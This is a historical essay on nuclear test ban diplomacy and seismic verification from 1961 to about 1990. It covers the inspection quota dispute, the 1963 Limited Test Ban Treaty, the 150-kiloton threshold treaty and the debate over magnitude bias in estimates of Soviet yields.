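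Seismology had little to do with this. The Soviet government blamed the French tests and the crisis over West Berlin, though Richards and Zavales note that it had obviously been preparing the series for some time. On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which each country would monitor with its own instruments. Khrushchev refused. Kennedy had already ordered American underground tests to resume. He said of the first three Soviet explosions, "They had spit in our eye three times." He wanted the first American test to be larger than the first Soviet one, but the device ready on 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons.

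In November the Soviet Union proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and an unpoliced pause in underground tests until governments agreed on controls. It also withdrew its offer of three inspections. It argued that national technical means, monitoring that a state does with its own instruments and without the other side's help, would be enough. The United States and Britain rejected any plan without a control system, and the Geneva conference closed in January 1962. When talks resumed that March in a committee of eighteen nations, the Americans gave up the 4.75 threshold because magnitudes were so hard to determine, but still insisted on inspections.

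Meanwhile, six American-run seismic stations and one in Sweden had recorded the first Soviet underground nuclear test, on 11 October 1961, with a magnitude of about 4.8. Few people heard of it. When the United States announced a larger Soviet underground test the following February, newspapers called that test the first, and supporters of a ban praised how quickly monitors had detected it.

### What VELA found

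The American stations belonged to a new worldwide network of about 125, which grew out of Project VELA, the Defense Department's research programme on detecting nuclear tests. VELA followed the recommendations of the Berkner Panel and greatly expanded American seismology, which had received about $0.7 million a year in national support before 1960. The panel asked for about $18 million a year, and the government spent on that scale.

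By the summer of 1962 the researchers had found that the Soviet Union had far fewer earthquakes than American officials had assumed. The old estimate, extrapolated from records for 1932 and 1936, was 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4.0. Better data cut these figures to about 40 and 170. Soviet scientists had disputed the American numbers for years, and Burr and Montford report that some Air Force scientists had doubts too. The work was so highly classified that several years passed before a fresh evaluation found the error.

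VELA also improved the instruments. Seismometers in deep boreholes, away from much of the surface noise, had a signal-to-noise ratio five to ten times higher. Where noise limits detection, this lowers the smallest detectable magnitude by 0.7 to 1 unit. Filtering the combined signals of many surface instruments also helped.

Other results were discouraging. An explosion in alluvium, loose sediment such as gravel and sand, sent out waves a seventh as strong as an equal explosion in tuff, the volcanic rock of the Nevada tests, and a fourteenth as strong as one in granite. A government could therefore hide a larger test in alluvium, though the ground would probably cave in and leave a mark on the surface.

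GNOME, a 3-kiloton explosion in a New Mexico salt bed on 10 December 1961, produced stronger seismic waves than the 5-kiloton LOGAN test, and they reached stations in Japan and Sweden. Scientists had expected weak signals, perhaps two and a half times smaller than those from an equal explosion in tuff. The result was good news for detection but awkward for estimating yield, because it showed American scientists that no single formula relating magnitude to yield would work everywhere.

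Analysts also calculated the wrong location for GNOME from the stations' data. To locate an event from the arrival times of its waves, they must assume how fast the waves travelled. The speed in the Earth's crust turned out to vary from region to region, and the error in the assumed speed produced a false position and depth. The device had exploded about 350 metres down, but the estimated depth was 130 kilometres.

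GNOME would have escaped detection under the inspection rules that Moscow had suggested in 1960. Those rules allowed inspectors to search 200 square kilometres around the estimated position, a circle about 16 kilometres across, and the true site lay outside it. They also excluded anything deeper than 60 kilometres. Seismologists could correct for local wave speeds once they had measured them, but a state testing secretly in a new region would be unlikely to supply the measurements.

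### Fewer stations, same quarrel

The negotiators learned of these findings before Washington had decided what to do with them. On 14 July 1962 Dean reportedly told journalists at Geneva airport that stations inside the Soviet Union might no longer be necessary. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Washington corrected him the same day.

Two weeks later Kennedy's advisers discussed cutting the worldwide network from 180 stations to 50, and those on Soviet soil from 19 to 5. Franklin Long, a scientist at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the smaller network would work down to 20 kilotons in tuff, compared with one kiloton for the Geneva network. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy* records "considerable confused discussion" after this. A panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, estimated that the system in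 that August's draft treaty would detect tests of 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff and 10 to 20 in alluvium. By that estimate, the monitors would miss far less than Long had told the president.

The United States and Britain presented two draft treaties on 27 August. One banned all tests and provided for an international commission of scientists and an unstated number of inspections. The other banned tests everywhere except underground and needed no inspectors. Moscow rejected the first because of the inspections, which it said the West would use for spying, and the second because it allowed underground tests.

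After the Cuban missile crisis that October, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He believed that Dean had told a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four would satisfy Washington. Dean said the only figure he had mentioned was eight to ten. No American record of the conversation exists, but the interpreter supported Dean's account. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), dated 28 December 1962, presented eight to ten as a large concession that he had hoped Moscow would match. Khrushchev felt that he had already made a concession of his own.

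| When | American and British demand, inspections a year | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| August 1962 | Fewer than before, no figure given | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The sides were closer than the table suggests. In January 1963 Kennedy privately authorised William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to settle for five inspections. The Soviet negotiators would discuss only two or three, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

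### What an inspection was for

Inspections were meant to resolve cases that could not be settled from seismic records, by sending a team to look for traces of a nuclear explosion. The team would probably find no debris, so inspections were an unreliable way to get proof. Their main purpose was to deter governments from cheating through the threat of a visit.

Seismologists could estimate how many events would look suspicious. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a Federation of American Scientists newsletter report on congressional hearings that March, states that instruments outside the Soviet Union could definitely identify 20 of the roughly 170 shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 each year. For another 75, the records would suggest an earthquake without proving it, and the last 75 would remain unidentified. The United States was then asking for seven inspections.

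Suppose that inspectors choose at random among 75 unidentified events, and that some of these are secret tests. The chance that they visit at least one of the test sites in a year is:

| Inspections a year | One secret test | Five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 19% |
| 7 | 9% | 40% |
| 10 | 13% | 52% |
| 20 | 27% | 80% |

Real inspectors would choose sites better than chance, because officials planned to set aside events in remote places or under deep water and to use intelligence reports. But inspectors might also search the right place and find nothing. No seismologist could say which line of the table was sufficient, because the answer depends on how much a government fears exposure and what it hopes to gain from five small tests. According to Jacobson and Stein, many of the American scientists at the 1959 talks had already concluded that the number was essentially a political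 matter, as the Soviet side maintained.

The number of inspections the United States demanded partly followed the evidence. Its 1960 proposal to inspect 20 per cent of located events above magnitude 4.75 meant twenty inspections a year if there were 100 such earthquakes. If there were 40, it meant eight, the lower end of the range Dean offered in the autumn of 1962. But the 20 per cent did not come from seismology. The United States had also abandoned the threshold by 1962, and 20 per cent of the 170 earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 would have been 34. The American demand fell to seven although the proposed ban had become stricter.

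The Soviet number had even less to do with measurement. On 7 January 1963 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that inspection was in general "not necessary" and that he was offering two or three visits only for the sake of agreement. In a joint letter that April, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan traced the gap to "two different lines of reasoning". They suggested a single quota covering several years, which would be more flexible than an annual one. They also described a deadlock over procedure, in which Moscow wanted to agree on the number first and the West wanted to settle how inspections would work before committing to one.

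Critics in Congress attacked the falling numbers. Senator Thomas Dodd argued in a letter reprinted by FAS that five years of concessions had left the inspection system a "hollow shell", and that methods of hiding tests had improved faster than methods of detecting them. Dodd largely agreed with Adrian Fisher of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency about what the instruments could do. Fisher had conceded in an earlier letter that individual tests might go undetected, but he thought unlimited testing by everyone was the greater risk.

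### Sealed stations

In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic seismic stations inside each country, which seemed to offer an alternative to inspectors. They made the proposal at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings between scientists from East and West. The stations, known as "black boxes", would be large underground vaults that international staff would visit and reseal. A state could not easily tamper with the records, and no foreigner would live at the site.

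Khrushchev offered three boxes, but Kennedy objected to the proposed sites because all of them lay outside the most seismically active areas. A station far from earthquake zones picks up more events, but seismologists need instruments close by to tell which events are earthquakes. Kennedy wanted stations near Kamchatka in the far east and Tashkent in Central Asia, perhaps with others across the border in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan. Khrushchev agreed to move two. In the January talks, the Americans thought that as few as seven boxes might be enough, but the Soviet side stayed at three.

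Witnesses at the March hearings estimated that the boxes would improve identification by 15 to 60 per cent. If that meant resolving the same share of the 75 unidentified events, between 30 and 64 a year would remain. The boxes could reduce the need for inspections but, in 1963, could not remove it. Kennedy pointed out that none of the American scientists at the Pugwash meeting was a seismologist.

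### Moscow, July 1963

On 10 June Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained, and that the three powers would soon hold talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time did not ask for a pause in underground tests.

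Averell Harriman, who led the American mission, had instructions to seek a complete ban but settle for a partial one. The talks opened on 15 July, and Khrushchev immediately withdrew his offer of inspections. When the Western negotiators promised safeguards against spying, he compared them to a cat that swore to leave the mice and the bacon alone. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, asked to meet Soviet colleagues and learned that all were away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable. The negotiators then took up the August 1962 draft of a partial ban and finished the text on 25 July. The foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

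The Limited Test Ban Treaty, printed in full in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, has five short articles. Besides banning tests in the three environments, it forbids any explosion that spreads debris across a border. The drafters added this rule so that no state could cover a surface explosion with a little earth and call it an underground test. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject threaten its supreme interests. The Americans wanted this clause mainly in case China tested a nuclear weapon. In the preamble, the three governments say they want to end radioactive contamination and keep negotiating towards a ban on all tests.

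The treaty has no provision for verification, such as control posts, inspectors or a commission, because its negotiators assumed that each side would monitor the other with its own instruments.

### The price of eighty votes

The United States could ratify the treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting agreed, and Kennedy wanted a larger majority than that. He believed that the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, was essential. In April they had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep the United States superior in nuclear weapons. In August they endorsed the treaty on four conditions:

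- an extensive programme of underground tests;
- well-maintained weapons laboratories;
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
- better means of detecting violations.

Kennedy accepted all four conditions. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later called this "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The third condition alone cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion by 1993, when Congress ended the programme.

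The heads of the two weapons laboratories disagreed about the treaty. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supported it if the government committed to vigorous underground testing, while John Foster of Livermore urged the Senate to reject it. Edward Teller told the senators that ratifying it would give away the country's future safety. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than it needed.

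### Why underground tests stayed legal

The limits of seismology are the obvious reason the treaty left out underground tests, and Richards and Zavales think that doubts about detection strongly helped to prevent a complete ban. Those doubts were reasonable in 1963, when some 75 Soviet earthquakes a year could not be identified as earthquakes from outside the country. But difficulty of detection does not fully explain which tests the treaty banned. Nitze's panel had judged that tests in outer space and in inland waters would also be hard to detect, and the treaty bans both without any means of checking.

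Better measurements did not bring the two governments together either. During 1962 and early 1963, VELA research cut the estimated number of suspicious earthquakes by about half or more, and the United States reduced the number of inspections it demanded by about two-thirds. The Soviet Union kept its offer at two or three inspections, then withdrew it. Once Khrushchev refused to accept any inspectors, further progress in seismology could have led to a complete ban only if the Americans had been willing to do without them.

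Soviet secrecy explains Khrushchev's position on inspections better than any seismic estimate does. Wolfgang Panofsky told Congress in 1960 that Moscow had a strong interest in keeping foreigners out and little interest in reliable controls, because nobody could test secretly in the West. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that if inspectors had come, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His fear of spying had some basis. American officials had valued inspection partly as a way of opening up Soviet society, and in late 1962 the KGB caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had been passing secrets to the West.

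Secrecy does not explain everything, since Khrushchev was willing for a time to admit three teams a year, and four more would have exposed little more of the country. He also distrusted the scientific case for inspections, and told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured them were working for governments that wanted to plant spies.

In Washington the obstacle was the Senate. Richards and Zavales conclude that a complete ban would have lacked enough support there even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections. Nobody can test that judgment, because no such treaty came to a vote at the time, but it is plausible. The Joint Chiefs wanted more underground tests in return for supporting a partial ban, and a complete ban would have ended those tests. Their objection would have applied even if seismometers could detect every Soviet explosion.

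The weapons laboratories could not veto a treaty, but they too had influence through the Senate. Civilian advisers judged the risk of cheating quite differently. Leland Haworth of the Atomic Energy Commission told Kennedy in July 1962 that the Soviet Union could gain no decisive technical advantage by cheating. He thought the main danger was that scientists who expected to test in secret would keep working on new ideas. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought the United States was at greater risk without a test ban than with one.

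The Cuban crisis explains the treaty's timing better than its terms. It made both leaders more anxious for an agreement, and Khrushchev cited it in his December letter as a reason to settle the smaller question of tests. But the inspection talks that followed failed within weeks. Khrushchev also had motives unrelated to seismology or Cuba. By July 1963 the Soviet quarrel with China was bitter, and Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty as a way to isolate China, which would refuse to sign it.

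Either Soviet secrecy or the Senate could probably have stopped a complete ban in 1963 on its own. Uncertainty about earthquakes let both sides argue in technical terms about objections they held for other reasons. But it was also a real difficulty for people like Kennedy and Foster, who wanted the treaty and had to defend it.

### How much fallout counted

Fallout had the clearest influence on which tests the treaty banned. Radioactivity rose sharply around the world after the Soviet and American tests of 1961 and 1962, and the treaty's preamble includes a promise to end the contamination. Khrushchev told Harriman that a ban in the three environments met the demands of world opinion. Kennedy was sensitive to it too. When he approved the American atmospheric series in April 1962, he worried that someone would photograph a mushroom cloud in Nevada, and he wanted the Nevada test left until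 last.

Evidence of harm did not, however, produce the treaty by itself. The Western powers offered to ban atmospheric tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Moscow refused each time, although by 1962 scientists had been measuring strontium in bones for years. Moscow agreed to such a ban in July 1963, when Khrushchev dropped his demand for a pause in underground tests.

The United States also had less to lose than before by giving up atmospheric tests. American strategy was turning towards attacks on Soviet weapons, for which very large bombs were less useful, and American laboratories were ahead in underground testing. In July 1962 McNamara advised Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The military could accept a ban that ended fallout because testing would continue underground.

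### After the treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out more than 550 atmospheric tests before the treaty, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). Neither tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric testing, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but fallout still decreased greatly. The treaty now has 125 parties, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

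Tests moved underground, where states set off more than 1,500 over the next thirty years. The treaty did little to hinder weapons designers, but it removed the harm to the public that had made testing so widely discussed, and governments did not return to serious negotiations on a complete ban until the late 1970s.

Some debris still escaped from underground tests. On 18 December 1970 an American test called BANEBERRY split the ground in Nevada and sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high. Eighty-six workers needed decontamination, and Canadian instruments detected particles that had crossed the border. American aircraft and stations had been detecting debris from Soviet underground tests since January 1965.

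The two governments had evidence about compliance with the debris rule but mostly chose not to use it. Moscow thought the rule covered only radioactive particles, while Washington thought it also covered gases. After some early protests, both treated leaks as a private matter under what one American official called a "gentleman's agreement". The State Department worried that publicity would turn people against nuclear testing in general.

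### The network nobody built

Seismologists solved much of the identification problem soon after the treaty. In a June 1963 paper, James Brune and colleagues at Columbia University had already compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Among events with regional waves (which travel through the crust) of the same size, most earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than those of any explosion. The earlier test used the direction of the first movement and had failed because noise so often hid it. The new test used the size of whole wave trains, which is much easier to measure.

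Later researchers tried the new comparison on events of magnitude 4.5 and above. They could identify 90 per cent as earthquakes from their depth or their position at sea, and they used the comparison to classify the rest. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitors had the capability that the United States had wanted in 1963, although they would have needed more stations in Europe and Asia.

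Richards and Zavales also estimate that the 170-station network of 1958, if governments had built it, could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3. American officials had asked for about magnitude 4. The estimate is based on later networks, including one for the 1996 treaty with only 50 main stations. Richards and Zavales call this a tenfold improvement, which is the difference in wave amplitude, but the difference in yield is larger. By the formula for the main Soviet test site, magnitude 4 corresponds to about a quarter of a kiloton and magnitude 3 to about 12 tons.

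The estimate was made with hindsight. The later networks used better instruments than anyone could have installed in 1963, and the Geneva network would have needed control posts on Soviet soil, which Moscow never finally agreed to. A government could also have muffled its tests. The cavity in the STERLING test lowered the magnitude by about 1.8 units. By the formula for the main Soviet site, packed explosions of 3 and 60 kilotons have magnitudes of about 4.8 and 5.8. Muffling of that strength, if it worked equally well at those sizes, would lower them to about 3 and 4. Even so, a network that worked down to magnitude 3 instead of 4 would have cut the largest test that could be hidden this way from about 60 kilotons to about 3.

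## 1963 to 1990: The 150-kiloton limit and the dispute over Soviet yields

By the late 1960s seismologists could usually tell earthquakes from explosions by comparing an event's surface waves with its P-waves. Both kinds of wave later became central to a dispute over how large Soviet explosions were.

### Long waves and short waves

An earthquake sends out long waves because rock slips over a large area. A nuclear explosion is small and sudden, so it sends out mostly short ones. Seismologists measure P-wave magnitude from waves that take about one second per cycle and surface-wave magnitude from waves that take about twenty, so the two magnitudes reflect the strength of an event's short and long waves.

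Analysts plot the two magnitudes against each other. Earthquakes fall into one band and explosions into another because earthquakes make stronger surface waves. Unlike first motion, this comparison could show that an event was an explosion, but not whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical.

The method had weaknesses. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that some Nevada explosions fell between the bands, and that the bands differed from region to region. Surface waves from events below about magnitude 4.5, especially explosions, were often too weak to record from outside the country. Waves from other earthquakes hid the surface waves of 10 to 20 per cent of small events.

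The comparison came too late for the 1963 treaty. James Brune and his colleagues published their results only weeks before the Moscow talks, and seismologists gave little weight to a method until they had tried it on many recorded earthquakes and explosions. They had learned this caution in the early 1960s, when theory predicted that explosions would produce almost no waves that shake the ground from side to side, but some explosions produced strong ones because they released stress already stored in the rock.

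*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that American seismologists established between 1965 and 1970 that they could identify explosions down to a magnitude of about 4.75, the threshold that Washington had proposed in 1960. That magnitude corresponded to 10 to 15 kilotons in hard rock in Nevada. The weapons laboratories replied that this made no difference, because designers could develop a weapon without testing above 10 to 20 kilotons. A hydrogen bomb has two stages, and a designer who has tested the small first stage can often work out how the whole weapon will perform. No serious talks on a complete ban were under way by then.

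### Choosing 150 kilotons

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, could not finish a treaty on long-range missiles in time for their Moscow summit in the summer of 1974, so they agreed to limit the size of underground tests instead. By then, both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads. According to Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who helped negotiate the test treaty, the United States conducted seven tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973, and the Soviet Union conducted eighteen. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007) recalls that the delegations wrote the text in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank.

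The weapons establishments on both sides wanted a limit that allowed larger tests. Timerbaev recalls that the Soviet ministries suggested a sliding scale, with one or two explosions a year above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The delegation dropped the idea because it would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and because a ban that allowed a one-megaton test would have been hard to defend in public.

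In a joint paper, the US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission asked for a threshold at seismic magnitude 5.8, with five tests a year allowed above it for a limited period, and for no limit at all before July 1976 (DoD and AEC 1974). This threshold would have been as unequal as the one proposed in 1960, because by later formulas magnitude 5.8 corresponds to about 200 kilotons in Nevada and about 60 in Kazakhstan. A limit in kilotons is the same for both countries, but it requires converting each magnitude into a yield.

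Two accounts of how the leaders chose the 150-kiloton limit conflict. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150, having learned overnight that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger would accept nothing lower. Timerbaev repeats a story that a former aide of Kissinger's told at an embassy reception in 1984. In it, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, and Nixon then talked Brezhnev down to 150. Timerbaev was not in the room and does not vouch for the details.

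In neither account did anyone choose 150 kilotons because of what seismometers could measure. Stations outside the Soviet Union could easily detect and identify explosions of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons, and the percentage uncertainty in their yield estimates was about the same at all three levels. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen because it interfered least with the American weapons programme and removed a Soviet advantage. Large explosions in Nevada had damaged buildings in Las Vegas, so the United States could no longer test at that size there, while the Soviet Union had an isolated Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, where it was thought to have tested at up to three megatons.

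Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. In a broadcast afterwards, recorded by the State Department, Nixon said that it "extends significantly the earlier steps toward limiting tests". But the 150-kiloton limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and it did not apply until the end of March 1976. Both governments carried out many large tests in the interval. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told the Senate in 1987 that the American tests had supplied enough data for the warheads of two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II, and for a new bomb. He assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same.

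The delay left time to negotiate a companion treaty on explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals or storage caverns. This treaty was needed because nobody could tell a peaceful nuclear explosion from a military one. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 applied the 150-kiloton limit to each explosion and allowed groups of explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons. If a group exceeded 150 kilotons, foreign observers could attend to check the individual yields. Khrushchev had refused any inspectors in 1963, but his successors accepted observers on Soviet soil in this case because they wanted to continue their civil explosions. They kept the observers away from the devices.

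For ordinary weapons tests, each side would rely on its own instruments. To help each side estimate the other's yields, the treaty's protocol required the two governments to exchange geological data and the yields of two past explosions from each distinct part of their test sites. But the exchange would happen only on ratification, which took sixteen years. Until 1988 the United States had to estimate Soviet yields without this data.

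### Why Soviet explosions looked bigger

In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT under an Alaskan island. When seismologists put its P-wave magnitude into the formula they used for Nevada, they got 300 kilotons.

The cause is the upper mantle, the layer below the Earth's crust, which P-waves pass through on their way to distant stations. Under Nevada, where the crust is stretching, the mantle is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten. Hot rock absorbs much of the waves' energy, particularly at high frequencies. The mantle beneath the Alaskan site and the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cooler and absorbs less, so an explosion there produces larger signals at distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada. This difference is called magnitude bias. At these sizes, the logarithm of yield rises by 1.25 for each unit of magnitude, so LONGSHOT's apparent yield,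 3.75 times too large, implies a bias of about 0.46 units.

Several independent kinds of evidence supported this explanation. Measurements in the western United States show high heat flow and high electrical conductivity, both signs of hot rock. Surface waves provided a more direct test because they travel through the outer layers and largely avoid the hot zone. One formula relates their magnitude to yield for explosions in hard rock at many sites around the world. Evernden and Marsh used it to calculate the yields of 33 Soviet tests, then calculated them again from P-waves with the Nevada formula. The P-wave yields were three to four times as large.

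Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, had helped demonstrate the effect in the early 1970s and had a stake in its acceptance. But his explanation also accounted for LONGSHOT, whose yield the United States knew.

### One magnitude, several yields

In 1976 the Air Force centre that monitors foreign nuclear tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the centre's estimates needed a correction for bias, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data indicated.

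According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel cautiously chose a value that was unlikely to be too large, because too large a correction might make an illegal explosion appear lawful. Evernden and Marsh say that the government never gave a reason, and that the figure of 0.2 was set by "bureaucratic fiat" despite evidence for at least 0.40.

Even a small correction changes the estimated yield a great deal. For large explosions in hard rock in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh give the formula

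log Y = 1.25m − 4.95

where m is the P-wave magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. In the years after 1976 the largest explosions in Kazakhstan reached a magnitude of 6.2. With no correction, log Y is 7.75 − 4.95 = 2.80, which gives about 630 kilotons. Subtracting the bias from 6.2 first gives:

| Correction for bias | Magnitude used | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official value from 1977 | 6.0 | 355 kilotons |
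| 0.35, the value in calculations that the Office of Technology Assessment published | 5.85 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's value for Kazakhstan | 5.75 | 173 kilotons |

The official correction could therefore make a compliant Soviet test look like a violation. American estimates would put a test of exactly 150 kilotons at 308 kilotons if the true bias was 0.45, and at 231 kilotons if it was 0.35.

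The last two rows of the table are still above 150, so the bias alone did not establish Soviet compliance. Evernden and Marsh found that five large Kazakh tests averaged about 175 kilotons even with their correction. They suspected a small error in the formula or an unusual feature of the rock, and thought the Soviet Union had nothing to gain from testing at 175 instead of 150. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, by Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University, instead found that the seven largest Soviet explosions up to 1982 were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kilotons. Sykes and colleagues later recalculated the six largest Kazakh tests between 1976 and 1986, correcting the reading at each station and using surface waves where they had them. The yields ranged from 140 to 161 kilotons and averaged 150.

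### The charge of "likely" violations

From the early 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the treaty, repeating the charge in reports to Congress in 1985 and 1987. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, makes the case in detail.

The Heritage Foundation's best argument compared explosions at the same site. Their waves pass through much the same rock, so analysts can compare their sizes without knowing the correction for bias. By the foundation's account, tests in Kazakhstan after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those of 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were at the limit, the later ones were at about 300 kilotons, and if the later ones were at the limit, the Soviet Union had spent more than two years testing at half the size it was allowed. The foundation found the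 second possibility incredible, adding that Moscow had just deployed missiles with much larger warheads and had every reason to test them at full power. It suspected that the Carter administration had adopted the 1977 correction to avoid confronting Moscow.

The largest magnitudes did rise, from 5.8 to 6.2, which by the Nevada formula is a threefold increase in yield. But the conclusion that the Soviet Union was cheating assumed that its first tests under the treaty were as large as the treaty allowed. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that Kazakh tests had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty applied, and that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. It also thought that a government that had been cheating would have been unlikely to offer, as Moscow did in 1987, to let Americans calibrate its test site, since the results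 would reveal the yields of past tests as well as future ones.

With a correction lower than 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and the same method put about as many American tests above the limit. Measurement errors alone would produce this result if both countries were testing up to the limit. Statisticians at Livermore, a weapons laboratory with little reason to favour Moscow or a test ban, concluded that the Soviet Union was keeping to some limit and that 150 kilotons fitted the data.

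Evernden and Marsh tried a different check. They reasoned that both countries' hydrogen bombs used a first stage of roughly 10 to 20 kilotons, so both should have carried out many tests of that size. Without a correction for bias, the estimated yields for the first three years of Soviet underground testing included none between 10 and 14 kilotons and were most often about 100 kilotons. With a correction of 0.45, the pattern closely resembled the American one. This check supports the seismic evidence but is not conclusive, because it assumes that Soviet designers worked as American ones did.

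Administration officials sometimes made a weaker argument than the Heritage Foundation's. In June 1988 a member of Congress asked William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, to explain the finding of a likely violation. Burns replied that the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely." His answer treated doubt about the measurements as evidence of a violation. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and reported only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

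Better evidence arrived after a Soviet journal published the yields of 96 early explosions in 1989. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, first derived a formula for the main Kazakh testing area from explosions elsewhere, correcting for bias, and then found that the three largest published Soviet yields there fell very close to it. His formula,

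m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y

gives 150 kilotons at magnitude 6.2. The 1992 formula that Richards and Zavales cite gives 215, so the P-wave magnitude in a published bulletin is still a poor guide to whether a given test was slightly over the line. Combining P-waves with another kind of wave, Sykes estimated individual yields to within about 14 per cent. The largest underground explosion ever held in that area had a yield of 193 kilotons and took place in July 1973, before the treaty existed. A few later tests may have gone a little above 150, and an understanding between the two governments tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Nothing in these results supports tests at 300.

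### Who was making the argument

Many of the critics had taken part in the events they described. Gregory van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaigning group that put its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. In their article, they accuse officials of misrepresenting technical uncertainty to keep testing. Sykes and Paul Richards, who both published on Soviet yields, sat on the study's advisory panel, so the study and the academic papers are not fully independent of each other. The panel also included people from Livermore and Los Alamos, and its chairman came from neither side.

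Opponents of test limits had interests too. The Heritage Foundation argued that the treaty would harm the United States even with perfect verification, because the country needed to test larger warheads. The Defense Department, which opposed further limits, helped judge whether the existing limit could be verified.

### What "a factor of two" means

Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American side in the new testing talks, told senators in 1987 that seismic estimates had a factor-of-two uncertainty. A Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have, "with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons". A listener could easily conclude that 300-kiloton tests were probably going unnoticed.

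Estimates cluster near the true value. For a 150-kiloton explosion, 95 per cent of them fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half fall between 118 and 190. A 300-kiloton test would rarely be measured at 150 or less.

A second misreading was that the uncertainty range left room for cheating. Part of the uncertainty is random scatter, which a cheating government cannot control. If it sets off a 300-kiloton explosion, the estimated yield is as likely to be 600 kilotons or more as 150 or less, and each further test adds to the risk of being caught. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan raised this with Milo Nordyke, Livermore's head of verification, who agreed that a 300-kiloton explosion could well look like 450 or 500.

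Systematic error is more dangerous. If American estimates had consistently been too low, and Moscow had known it, Soviet designers could have repeatedly tested above the limit. In fact the bias correction was too small, which made the estimates too high. This could lead to false accusations if the Soviet Union was complying, but it would not hide violations. Officials who distrusted the evidence for a larger correction could not be sure of this, but the treaty's data exchange offered a simple remedy. Critics objected that the Soviet Union could supply false yields, and the Office of Technology Assessment agreed that many experts doubted the value of figures nobody could check.

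The number itself was out of date. It assumed that analysts used P-waves alone. Random errors in different kinds of wave are largely independent, so combining methods reduces them. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = K<sup>1/√Z</sup>

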